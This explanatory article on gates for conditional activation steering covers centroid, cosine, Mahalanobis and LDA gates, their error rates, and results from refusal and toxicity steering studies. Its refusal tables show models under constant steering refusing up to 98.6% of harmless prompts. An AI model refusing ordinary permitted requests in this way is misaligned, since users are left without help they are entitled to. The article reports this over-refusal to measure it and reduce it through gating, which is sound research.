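# How reliable distance-based gates are for conditional activation steering

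## What a conditional intervention is and how a gate decides

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by altering its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. Developers have two older ways of adapting a trained model: fine-tuning, which changes the weights (the parameters learned in training), and prompting, which changes the input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes steering as a third kind of adaptation, which changes the model's intermediate computation while leaving the weights and input unchanged. Developers can turn steering off at any time.

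A conditional intervention is steering that happens only when some condition holds, such as the user asking for something harmful. The gate is the rule that checks the condition. Many gates do this by measuring how close the model's current internal state is to its average state on known examples.

### The gated update

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents each token position as a vector of d numbers, called the activation h. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, d is 4,096. Steering usually acts on the residual stream, the running representation that passes from one layer to the next.

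To build a steering vector v, a developer collects examples that show a behaviour and examples that do not, records the activations for both sets, and subtracts one average from the other. For refusal, the two sets might be answers that decline a request and answers that comply. Adding v to an activation then moves it towards refusal. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, write the conditional version of this step in a form that covers most of the methods in use:

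h ← h + g(h)·α·v

Here α is the steering strength, which the developer sets, and g(h) is the gate's output, a number between 0 and 1. The model runs unmodified when g(h) is 0 and is steered at full strength when g(h) is 1. Ordinary, unconditional steering is the special case where g(h) is 1 for every input.

The vector v and the gate g can come from different data, because v determines what the steering does and g determines when it applies. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) took its refusal vector from refusing and complying answers, but fitted its gate on harmful and harmless prompts.

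### What it costs to steer every input

Lee and colleagues also tested steering without a gate. Without any steering, Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter chat model, refused 19.3% of their harmful test prompts and 1.0% of their harmless ones. With the refusal vector added to every input, it refused 98.0% of the harmful prompts and 91.8% of the harmless ones, which made it useless as an assistant. With the gate, it refused 83.3% and 2.4%. Across the seven models they tested, the models refused 46.0% to 98.6% of harmless prompts under constant steering and 1.8% to 6.8% under gated steering.

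Adding the gate lowered Hermes 2 Pro's refusal rate on harmful prompts by 14.7 percentage points. The gate probably missed more than 14.7% of those prompts, because the model refuses some of them even without steering.

Steering can also cause problems that are less visible than a wrong refusal. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested two Llama models on standard knowledge and reasoning benchmarks. Average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 62.3% with one vector at constant strength and 68.1% when a gate controlled that vector's strength. With two vectors at once, accuracy was 41.6% at constant strength and 63.9% with jointly trained gates. In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that their safety intervention caused unintended changes in 26.4% of outputs outside its target when it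 ran on every prompt, and in 0.1% when a gate controlled it. Gating barely changed the rate of harmful responses, which went from 26.3% to 26.7%.

Lowering the steering strength is no substitute for a gate. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of controlling a model, most of them forms of activation steering, and found that side effects generally grow with the intended effect. Lowering the strength therefore reduces harm mainly by reducing the intended effect. No activation steering method in the comparison, including two whose strength varies with the activation, produced a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without larger side effects. This suggests that a gate can prevent side effects on inputs that need no steering but does little to reduce them on inputs that do.

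Constant steering can weaken the effect the developer wants. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) built one steering vector for each of twenty safety principles. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, adding only the vectors that a gate selected reduced the rate of unsafe outputs by 0.45, while adding all twenty to every input reduced it by 0.05. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the reductions were 0.40 and 0.25. These figures are all multiples of 0.05, which suggests a small test set, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

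### Centroids, covariance and three measures of closeness

A gate needs some summary of what activations look like when the condition is present and when it is absent. The simplest is the centroid, the average activation of a class. Writing μ1 for the class where the condition is present and μ0 for the class where it is absent, and given n examples of a class,

μ = (sum of the n activations) / n

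The mean difference δ = μ1 − μ0 points from one centroid to the other.

A centroid gives the middle of a class but not its spread, which the d × d covariance matrix Σ describes. The entry in row i and column j is the average, over the examples, of coordinate i's deviation from its mean times coordinate j's deviation from its mean. The diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and the off-diagonal entries show which coordinates rise and fall together.

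Gates in current use rely on three measures.

- Euclidean distance: ‖h − μ‖ = √[(h − μ)ᵀ(h − μ)]. This is ordinary straight-line distance. It squares the difference in each coordinate, adds up the squares and takes the root.
- Cosine similarity: cos(h, c) = hᵀc / (‖h‖·‖c‖). This measures the angle between the activation and some direction c, and it ignores how long either vector is.
- Mahalanobis distance: √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]. This is straight-line distance after a rescaling that shrinks the directions in which the class varies a lot and stretches those in which it varies little.

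Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) chose the Mahalanobis distance in *In-Distribution Steering* because Euclidean distance treats every direction as equally informative, and they expected activations to vary little along the direction that carries the concept.

The choice of measure can reverse a gate's decision. Suppose μ0 is at (0, 0) and μ1 is at (4, 2), and that in both classes the two coordinates vary independently, with a standard deviation of 4 in the first and 1 in the second. An activation at (3, 0) is at a Euclidean distance of 3 from μ0 and 2.24 from μ1, so a Euclidean gate decides that the condition is present. The Mahalanobis distances are 0.75 from μ0 and 2.02 from μ1, so a Mahalanobis gate decides that it is absent, because a difference of 3 in the first coordinate is less than one standard deviation, while a difference of 2 in the second is two. The cosine between the activation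 and δ is 0.89, the same as for an activation at (30, 0), because cosine similarity ignores length. Cosine similarity also depends on where the origin is. Subtracting the same vector from every activation and centroid leaves the Euclidean and Mahalanobis distances unchanged but changes the angle between an activation and a fixed direction.

### Three gate designs

**Comparing two centroids.** The gate fires when the activation is closer to μ1 than to μ0. Li and colleagues use this design with Euclidean distance. For each safety principle they average the activations of examples judged safe and of examples judged unsafe, then compute

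‖h − μ(safe)‖ − ‖h − μ(unsafe)‖

and add that principle's steering vector when the result exceeds a margin. With a margin of zero, the boundary between firing and not firing is the flat plane halfway between the two centroids. A positive margin bends the boundary around the unsafe centroid, so the gate fires less often.

**Thresholding the distance to one centroid** requires examples of only one class, which helps when the other class is hard to collect or keeps changing. *TrajGuard* (2026), a defence against jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), tracks the Mahalanobis distance between the model's activations and a reference distribution of benign ones. Vogels and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the distances between a class's examples and its centroid. They also use the threshold to set the steering strength. Each activation receives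 the largest push that still leaves it within the threshold distance of the target class's centroid, or the push that brings it closest if none can bring it within that distance.

The region inside such a threshold is a ball for Euclidean distance and an ellipsoid for Mahalanobis distance. However, a large distance shows only that an input is unusual. A harmless request in a rare format can lie as far from the benign centroid as a harmful one.

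Some gates fire when the cosine between the activation and a stored direction passes a threshold, as in Lee and colleagues' conditional activation steering (CAST). Ding and colleagues apply this idea to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation with a few features from a large dictionary. They average the features over each prompt's tokens, subtract the average for harmless and general prompts from the average for harmful ones, and keep only the coordinates with the largest differences. The gate fires when a new prompt's features point closely enough in the resulting direction.

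### Counting a gate's errors

A gate can err by intervening when the condition is absent (a false firing) or by failing to intervene when it is present (a missed firing). The following counts are from an invented test of a gate on 500 prompts.

| | Condition present | Condition absent |
|---|---|---|
| Gate fires | 90 | 20 |
| Gate does not fire | 10 | 380 |
| Total | 100 | 400 |

The false-firing rate is 20 out of 400, or 5%. The missed-firing rate is 10 out of 100, or 10%. Each rate is calculated from its own column total, so neither depends on how common the condition is in the test set.

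Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A stricter threshold might cut false firings from 20 to 4 and raise missed firings from 10 to 30. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of true cases caught against the false-firing rate for every possible threshold. To choose a threshold, Ding and colleagues set a limit on false firings and take the threshold within that limit that opens the gate for the largest number of harmful prompts in their calibration data.

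AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, summarizes the curve in one number. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) explains its harm detector's AUROC as the chance that a randomly drawn harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one. A value of 1.0 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two benign prompts score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Because AUROC depends only on how the prompts are ranked, a gate with an AUROC near 1.0 can still misfire constantly if its developer sets the threshold badly.

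### Once per prompt or at every token, hard or graded

Lee and colleagues check the condition once, while the model first processes the prompt. If the gate fires, they apply the refusal vector at every later step of the response. Bosco and Srinivasan also decide per prompt, because tokens that follow a flagged prompt score as harmful too. A gate that checked each token would therefore keep firing and push the whole text towards refusal. But when the gate decides only once per prompt, one error affects the entire response, and the gate cannot react to harmful content that first appears in the answer.

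Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead compute the gate for every token at every steered layer, because a passage can begin harmlessly and turn toxic later. Nobody has labelled which individual tokens make a text toxic, so they train the gate on the average activation of each text and apply it to single tokens, whose activations vary more than the averages do. TrajGuard also takes a reading at each step of generation, but averages over the last three tokens to reduce fluctuations.

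A hard gate outputs 0 or 1, while a graded gate scales the push. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues use a graded gate, in which g(h) is a logistic classifier's estimated probability that a token belongs to the unwanted class. Gurgurov and colleagues replace the whole product g(h)·α with a trained linear function of h, which sets the strength directly at each layer.

Graded gates are not clearly better than hard ones. Fereidouni and colleagues compared the hard gate of CAST with the graded gate of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues under the same limit on lost capability. On Gemma-3 4B, 3.70% of outputs were toxic with the hard gate and 3.52% with the graded one, against 6.52% without steering. On Qwen-3 1.7B the order reversed, with 3.56% for the hard gate and 4.06% for the graded one. The two gates also compute their scores differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect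 of grading. Errors are also harder to count with a graded gate, because one that outputs 0.3 on every harmless token partly steers all of them without fully firing on any.

### Three views of how a gate should measure closeness

Some researchers hold that class averages are enough, because the line between two averages already captures most of what separates the classes. Others draw on discriminant analysis, the classical theory of sorting data into groups, and hold that a gate must model covariance, because how much a given distance matters depends on its direction. A third group argues for replacing averages with classifiers trained on labelled activations, or with comparison to stored individual examples.

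## The case for comparing an activation with class averages

A developer who builds a steering vector by subtracting one class average from another already has both averages, so a gate for the same distinction needs no new data. Gating on a different condition, such as whether a prompt is harmful, only requires computing class averages on a second set of examples.

Averages also take little memory and computation. With d = 4,096, two centroids hold 8,192 numbers. A covariance matrix for the same activations has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a developer who wants Mahalanobis distances must estimate all of them and then invert the matrix.

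Averages stabilise quickly as examples are added. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed mean differences for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat from random subsets drawn from a pool of 500 example pairs, and compared each with the mean difference from all 500. For most behaviours, the cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly inflated because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs, and behaviours that were hard to steer needed more examples.

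### The nearest-centroid gate as a linear test

The nearest-centroid gate fires when h is closer to μ1 than to μ0. Expanding the two squared distances gives

‖h − μ0‖² = hᵀh − 2hᵀμ0 + μ0ᵀμ0

‖h − μ1‖² = hᵀh − 2hᵀμ1 + μ1ᵀμ1

The term hᵀh appears in both, so it cancels when we subtract the second line from the first. Writing m = (μ0 + μ1)/2 for the midpoint between the centroids, what remains is

‖h − μ0‖² − ‖h − μ1‖² = 2δᵀ(h − m)

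The gate therefore fires when δᵀh > δᵀm. It computes the dot product of the activation and the mean difference and compares the result with a fixed number, so it doesn't need to compute any distances. In the earlier example, with μ0 at (0, 0), μ1 at (4, 2) and an activation at (3, 0), δᵀh is 12 and δᵀm is 10, so the gate fires.

When a gate and a steering vector are built from the same examples, both use δ, so the gate measures how far an activation already lies along the direction steering would push it.

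### When no other gate does better

Suppose that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same spherical covariance σ²I, which means that activations vary independently in every coordinate with the same standard deviation σ. The density of a class with centroid μ is then proportional to exp(−‖h − μ‖²/2σ²), and the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities is

ln[p1(h)/p0(h)] = (‖h − μ0‖² − ‖h − μ1‖²)/2σ² = δᵀ(h − m)/σ²

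If the classes are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the rule with the lowest expected loss picks the class with the higher density at h, which is the class with the nearer centroid. Under these assumptions, no classifier makes fewer errors on average than the nearest-centroid gate. If one class is more common or one kind of error is worse, the threshold moves but the direction δ stays the same.

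The same conclusion holds for non-Gaussian classes if both have the same density around their centroids, and that density depends only on distance from the centroid and falls as distance grows. The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the spread is equal in all directions.

### How often a linear gate errs

Consider any gate that fires when wᵀ(h − m) > 0, where w is some direction with wᵀδ > 0. Let both classes be Gaussian with a shared covariance Σ, which need not be spherical. The score wᵀ(h − m) is then Gaussian with variance wᵀΣw. Its mean is wᵀδ/2 when the condition is present and −wᵀδ/2 when it is absent. A missed firing is a score below zero in the first case, and a false firing is a score above zero in the second. By symmetry both have the same probability:

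error = Φ(−wᵀδ / (2√(wᵀΣw)))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For the nearest-centroid gate w is δ, and with spherical covariance the formula reduces to

error = Φ(−‖δ‖/2σ)

The error rate depends only on the distance between the centroids, measured in standard deviations. It is 31% at a distance of 1, 16% at 2, 6.7% at 3 and 2.3% at 4.

Class averages can work well in high dimensions because small differences add up. If the classes differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 4,096 independent coordinates, no single coordinate is useful on its own, but ‖δ‖/σ is 6.4 and the error is 0.07%, assuming exact centroids. An imperfect direction adds little error by itself. If w has cosine ρ with the true δ and the threshold stays at the midpoint, the spherical error is Φ(−ρ‖δ‖/2σ). When ‖δ‖/σ is 4, a cosine of 0.95 raises the error from 2.3%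 to 2.9%.

Unequal spread reduces accuracy more. In the earlier example, the standard deviations are 4 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The nearest-centroid gate errs 27% of the time, while a gate that ignored the first coordinate would err 16% of the time. This is because the mean difference is weighted mostly towards the first coordinate, where the centroids are furthest apart but the data are also noisiest.

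### Conditional activation steering

CAST, a method from Lee and colleagues, closely resembles this gate but measures an angle instead of a distance. For the harmfulness condition, it works as follows.

1. Lee and colleagues had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, 90 for each of 45 categories of harm, and paired each with a random harmless instruction.
2. At each layer they averaged the activations over all the tokens of a prompt, which gives one vector per prompt.
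3. They subtracted the midpoint of the two class averages from every vector.
4. They took the first principal component of the centred vectors, the direction in which these vary most, as that layer's condition vector c.
5. A grid search tried combinations of layer, threshold and comparison direction (firing above or below the threshold). It kept the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: the share of firings that are correct and the share of true cases caught.
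6. In use, the gate scores each prompt once, and steering stays on if the gate fires.

For Hermes 2 Pro, the search selected layer 7 of 32 and a gate that fired when the score was below 0.048. The settings do not carry over between models. Useful thresholds lay between 0.0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr, and the harmfulness gate fires above its threshold in four of the seven models and below it in the other three. IBM's software for the method averages over tokens by default but can use the last token instead. Lee and colleagues note that averaging could introduce a bias from prompt length.

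The method was tested on 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts not used for fitting. The table gives the percentage of prompts each model refused.

| Model | Harmful: no steering | Harmful: constant | Harmful: gated | Harmless: no steering | Harmless: constant | Harmless: gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 | 100.0 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 96.4 | 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 | 77.1 | 69.8 | 0.6 | 46.0 | 1.8 |
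| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1 | 93.3 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 89.6 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8 | 99.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 | 94.8 | 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 | 98.0 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 91.8 | 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 | 99.1 | 83.3 | 2.4 | 98.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 | 84.4 | 86.7 | 3.0 | 80.6 | 3.2 |

These refusal rates allow a rough estimate of the gate's own error rates. If the gate is as likely to fire on prompts the model would refuse without steering as on the rest, the refusal rate with the gate is an average of the rates under constant steering and without steering, with the constant-steering rate weighted by the share of prompts on which the gate fired. By this estimate, the gate for the first six models failed to fire on 17% to 24% of harmful prompts and fired on 0.6% to 7% of harmless ones. The calculation doesn't work for Qwen 1.5 32B, which refused more harmful prompts with the gate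 than under constant steering.

Two features of the test make the figures less certain. Lee and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any phrase from a list that included "sorry", "harm" and "consequences". The harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so the gate may have picked up differences in style as well as harmfulness.

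Their results agree with Braun's on the number of examples. Performance levelled off early as they added training prompts. They attribute this to the method's reliance on representations the model already has.

### What the CAST score measures

In its plain form, the score is the cosine between h and its projection onto c. The projection is

proj(h) = (cᵀh / cᵀc)·c

which is c multiplied by a number. Its length is |cᵀh|/‖c‖ and its dot product with h is (cᵀh)²/‖c‖². Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

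cos(h, proj(h)) = |cᵀh| / (‖h‖·‖c‖) = |cos(h, c)|

The projection of h onto c points along c when cᵀh is positive and along −c when it is negative, so the angle between h and its projection is never more than 90 degrees, and the score doesn't depend on the sign of cᵀh. With c = (1, 0), for example, the activations (3, 4) and (−3, 4) both score 0.6, although they lie on opposite sides of the origin along c.

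CAST's score is the same for c and −c, which is reasonable because a principal component has no preferred sign, since c and −c describe the same line. But the gate cannot separate two classes that lie at similar angles on opposite sides. This problem may not arise in practice, because CAST centres the activations when it computes c but not when it computes the score, so an offset shared by all activations can place both classes on the same side.

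In practice, Lee and colleagues replace the projection with tanh(proj(h)), applied to each coordinate, because they found the result more predictable. Tanh barely changes numbers near zero and squeezes large ones towards 1 or −1. If every coordinate of the projection is small, the score is still almost exactly |cos(h, c)|. If some are large, the compressed vector no longer points exactly along c. The score then depends on the length of h as well as its angle, and two activations at the same angle on opposite sides of c can score differently. An activation h and its opposite −h still always receive the same score, because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

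CAST is therefore an angle gate, and its link to the centroid gate runs through the condition vector. When the classes are equally large and share a covariance Σ, the covariance of the pooled, centred data is

Σ + δδᵀ/4

With spherical Σ, the variance is σ² + ‖δ‖²/4 along δ and σ² in every perpendicular direction. The first principal component is therefore parallel to δ, so CAST uses the same direction as the nearest-centroid gate under the assumptions that make that gate optimal. When the spread is unequal, the component can point elsewhere. The boundaries differ even when the directions match, because the centroid gate's boundary is a plane and CAST's threshold on |cos(h, c)| gives a double cone around the line through c. For activations of equal length on the same side of the origin, both gates reduce to a threshold on the same dot product.

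### Separation and the reliability of steering

There is also evidence that the line between two class averages captures something real about the model: the better it separates the classes, the better steering along it tends to work. Researchers measure the separation with the discriminability index d′. They project each activation onto δ and divide the distance between the two class means by the typical standard deviation within a class:

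d′ = ‖δ‖² / √(δᵀΣδ)

where Σ is the average of the two class covariances. This is the quantity in the error formula, which for the nearest-centroid gate becomes Φ(−d′/2).

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) first reported the pattern in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, and Braun's thesis describes it more fully. Each of the 36 datasets consists of questions with two possible answers, one of which shows a behaviour such as preferring a small immediate reward. Braun appended each answer in turn, recorded the activation at layer 13, and built a steering vector from 250 pairs. Braun then measured how much the vector raised the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour on 500 further questions. The vector lowered that preference for about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets. Datasets with a higher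 d′ had larger average effects and fewer such reversals, and both rank correlations were statistically significant.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, measured the relationship for six models and 38 multiple-choice datasets. They used a slightly different ratio, ‖δ‖² divided by the total variance of both classes over all coordinates. This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability, which they define as how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rises with steering strength. Within single models, the correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. It was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets, although the rank correlation fell to 0.56.

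They also ran a simulation to find out why. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated mean difference matched that direction. This suggests that steering works well with well-separated classes because their mean difference is close to the true direction, though Bhattarai and Alhanai stress that their evidence on real models is correlational.

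*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between the size of the activation difference and how strongly the steered model expressed the trait. This is compatible with the earlier finding because the study used the raw difference, without dividing by the spread within each class. The error formula gives no reason to expect a large ‖δ‖ to help if the spread is equally large.

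The outcome in these correlations is how far steering shifts an answer, so they don't measure how accurate a gate would be. The two classes are also the wrong ones for most gates. They contain the same questions with different answers attached, but a gate usually has to tell one kind of prompt from another before any answer exists.

Calculating d′ from the same activations that produced δ also biases it upwards. If each class is a sample of n activations from the same spherical Gaussian, d′ is about √(2d/n), where d is the number of dimensions. With 300 examples per class and 4,096 dimensions, that is 5.2, even though the classes do not differ. Real activations spread over fewer directions, so the bias is smaller, but measuring how much of a given d′ is real requires fresh examples.

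Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, come closest to testing the gate itself. They mainly used d′ to choose the layer at which to steer. On multiple-choice questions, steering at the layer with the highest d′ achieved a median of 83% of the best possible improvement. They also applied the nearest-centroid rule to answers instead of prompts, by feeding each steered answer back through the model without steering and checking on which side of the midpoint its activation fell along δ.

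For three behaviours with a d′ of roughly 5 to 10, the rule agreed almost perfectly with whether the answer showed the behaviour, with a Matthews correlation of 0.92 to 1.00 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). For the two behaviours with a d′ of 1.7 to 2.5, the correlation was between −0.07 and 0.30. The error formula predicts error rates of 11% to 20% for those two, which would give a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 when some 80% of answers show the behaviour, as they did here. The test sets had only 50 questions each, but the correlation fell short of the prediction in all three models. On free text, agreement varied widely between behaviours, models and ways of building the vector, although d′ was still useful for choosing layers.

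Classes with a low d′ along δ may still be separable along another direction. Braun projected the same activations onto the direction chosen by linear discriminant analysis, which takes covariance into account, and found that classes that overlapped along δ often no longer did. However, Braun tested the discriminant on the same 1,000 activations used to fit it. In 4,096 dimensions, some plane will separate almost any 1,000 points, whatever their labels, so the result does not show whether a gate that uses covariance would do better on new inputs.

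## The case for taking covariance into account

The nearest-centroid gate weights each coordinate by how far apart the class averages are in it, and ignores how much that coordinate varies within a class. A gate that uses the covariance can give noisy coordinates less weight. It can also cancel noise that coordinates share. If one coordinate carries the class difference plus some noise, and another carries only the same noise, subtracting the second from the first leaves a cleaner signal. Braun's test used the same activations to fit and evaluate the discriminant, so it could not show whether using the covariance helps on new inputs. Later measurements on held-out examples showed a large gain.

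### The best gate when both classes share a covariance

Suppose that both classes are Gaussian, with centroids μ0 and μ1 and the same covariance matrix Σ. The density of class c is then

p_c(h) = exp(−D_c²/2) / √((2π)ᵈ |Σ|), where D_c² = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

Here D_c is the Mahalanobis distance from the activation to that class's centroid, and |Σ| is the determinant of Σ. The denominator is the same for both classes, so it cancels when we take the ratio:

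ln[p1(h)/p0(h)] = (D0² − D1²)/2

If the classes are equally common and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the best rule fires when this is positive. In other words, it fires when the activation is closer to μ1 than to μ0 in Mahalanobis distance. Expanding the two squares, the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h appears in both and cancels, which leaves

(D0² − D1²)/2 = δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − m)

where m is again the midpoint between the centroids. This is linear discriminant analysis (LDA). It takes the dot product of the activation with

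w = Σ⁻¹δ

and fires when the result exceeds wᵀm. Comparing Mahalanobis distances to two centroids with a shared Σ is therefore the same rule as LDA. The boundary is a flat plane, as it is for the nearest-centroid gate, but Σ⁻¹ tilts it. Once the developer has computed w, the gate costs no more to run than the nearest-centroid gate.

The earlier formula for the error of a linear gate was Φ(−wᵀδ / (2√(wᵀΣw))). With w = Σ⁻¹δ, both wᵀδ and wᵀΣw equal δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, so

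error = Φ(−½√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ))

The square root is the Mahalanobis distance between the two centroids.

LDA also has a justification that doesn't assume Gaussian classes. Among all directions w, Σ⁻¹δ maximises Fisher's criterion, (wᵀδ)²/(wᵀΣw), which is the squared gap between the projected centroids divided by the projected variance within a class. This ratio depends only on means and covariances. If the classes aren't Gaussian, however, the direction that maximises it may not give the fewest errors.

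### Three directions on the same data

Suppose two classes have centroids μ0 = (0, 0) and μ1 = (2, 2), so that δ = (2, 2), and both have covariance Σ = diag(9, 1). The centroids are equally far apart in both coordinates, but the standard deviation is 3 in the first and 1 in the second.

LDA's direction is Σ⁻¹δ = (2/9, 2), which gives the second coordinate nine times the weight of the first. For example, an activation at (4, 0) is closer to μ1 than to the other centroid in Euclidean distance (2.83 against 4), so the nearest-centroid gate fires. The LDA score is (2/9)·3 + 2·(−1) = −1.33, so LDA does not fire. If the classes are equally common, the probability that the condition is present at this point is 21%.

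The table compares LDA with the nearest-centroid gate and with a gate along the first principal component, which Lee and colleagues use as the condition vector in CAST. Separation is the distance between the projected centroids, measured in within-class standard deviations, and each gate's threshold is halfway between them.

| Direction of the gate | Proportional to | Separation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
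| First principal component | (1, 0.12) | 0.75 | 35% |
| Mean difference (nearest centroid) | (1, 1) | 1.26 | 26% |
| LDA | (1, 9) | 2.11 | 15% |

The principal component does worst because it maximises total variance, whatever the source of that variance. In this example, the pooled covariance from the previous section is

Σ + δδᵀ/4 = [10, 1; 1, 2]

Noise contributes 9 of the 10 units of variance in the first coordinate, and the class difference δ contributes 1 unit in each coordinate. The first principal component therefore lies only 7 degrees from the noisy axis, although δ lies 45 degrees from it.

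The problem is worse if the centroids differ only in the quiet coordinate. Until they are more than 5.7 standard deviations apart, the component lies exactly along the noisy axis and its error is 50%. Beyond that distance it switches to the quiet axis, but LDA's error is already below 0.3% by then. CAST's search over layers may avoid this in practice, because it favours layers where the component happens to separate the training prompts.

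### How much the Euclidean gate can lose

The Kantorovich inequality limits the damage from ignoring covariance. Let λmax and λmin be the largest and smallest eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances along its longest and shortest principal axes. For any δ,

(δᵀδ)² / [(δᵀΣδ)(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] ≥ 4·λmax·λmin / (λmax + λmin)²

The left side is the square of the nearest-centroid gate's separation divided by LDA's. Writing κ = λmax/λmin and taking square roots gives

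separation(nearest centroid) / separation(LDA) ≥ 2√κ / (1 + κ)

In the example κ is 9, so the nearest-centroid gate keeps at least 60% of LDA's separation. It keeps exactly 60% because δ has equal components along the noisiest and quietest axes, which is the worst case. The next table shows the worst case for other values of κ when LDA's error is 2.3%.

| Largest variance ÷ smallest | Separation kept, at worst | Nearest-centroid error, at worst |
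|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 2.3% |
| 4 | 80% | 5.5% |
| 9 | 60% | 12% |
| 100 | 20% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 48% |

The bound guarantees that class averages are good enough when the variances are nearly equal, but it guarantees almost nothing when they are very unequal. Even then, the actual loss may be small, because it depends on the direction of δ. If δ lies along a principal axis, Σ⁻¹δ is parallel to δ, so the two gates are identical however large κ is.

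*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar result to justify evaluating steering directions by a version of Fisher's criterion. It shows that the mean difference equals the LDA direction when the variance is equal in all directions, and stays close to it when the ratio of variances is bounded. Developers can enforce such a bound by adding a constant to the diagonal of Σ, which also makes the matrix invertible when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

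### Measurements on held-out examples

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used that constant to compare a whole range of directions:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

A small λ gives a direction that depends strongly on the covariance, and a very large λ gives the mean difference. The tests covered Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on two concepts, whether an answer is true (2,938 held-out answers) and whether a review is positive (1,000 held-out reviews).

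In all six combinations, detection was best when λ was close to the average variance per dimension, which gives equal weight to the measured covariance and a spherical one. At that setting, the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. If the scores are Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, this corresponds to error rates of 7% to 11% for the adjusted direction and 19% to 43% for the mean difference. The held-out examples came from the same datasets as the fitting examples, so the result only covers new examples similar to those used for fitting.

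Steering gave the opposite result. Sadeghi and Becker compared how far each direction shifted the model's answers when all had the same side effect, measured as the change in next-token predictions on neutral sentences. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference in all six combinations. For truthfulness, the direction at λ equal to the average variance had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment it had 76% to 100%, but this fell to 22% to 54% when they built the directions from the texts they steered. In a sweep over ten layers per model, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 cases.

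The shared-noise example suggests why. If the condition affects only the first coordinate and both coordinates carry the same noise, the best detector subtracts the second from the first. A push along the detector's direction therefore also changes the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the condition. In the three models, the best-detecting directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25 to 0.46 with the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker assumed that only the component of a push along δ changes behaviour. That assumption correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases.

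A developer can therefore use one direction for the gate and another for steering. Sadeghi and Becker tried this on 4,000 factual questions. They steered the model towards "I don't know" along a mean-difference direction, but only when a covariance-adjusted gate flagged the question. They measured the benefit as extra abstentions on uncertain errors, which are wrong answers that the model rarely repeated when asked again, and the harm as abstentions on questions it had answered correctly.

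In Llama, the gate cut the harm from steering from 7 percentage points to 2 and kept 65% of the benefit. In Qwen, it cut the harm from 3 points to 0.8 and kept 84% of the benefit. In Gemma, the harm was already below 1 point and barely changed. Steering without a gate, weakened until it did the same harm, produced less benefit than gated steering in all three models (25 points against 29 in Llama, 12 against 25 in Qwen, and 15 against 17 in Gemma). But a simpler gate based on the model's uncertainty about its first answer token did better in Llama, so this gate does not consistently outperform gates that ignore activations.

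### A method that steers along the Fisher direction

*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) uses Σ⁻¹δ for both the gate and the push. Its method, DynaSteer, is meant to keep a model's mathematical reasoning on a path to the right answer.

To label training data, they stop the model at sentences where it is uncertain and let it finish the solution ten times. They label a sentence correct if all ten attempts succeed and wrong if all ten fail, and discard the rest. They then cluster the differences between correct and wrong activations and compute a separate direction for each cluster, because they found that the difference varies with the type of reasoning. They stabilise each covariance estimate by shrinking it towards the identity matrix.

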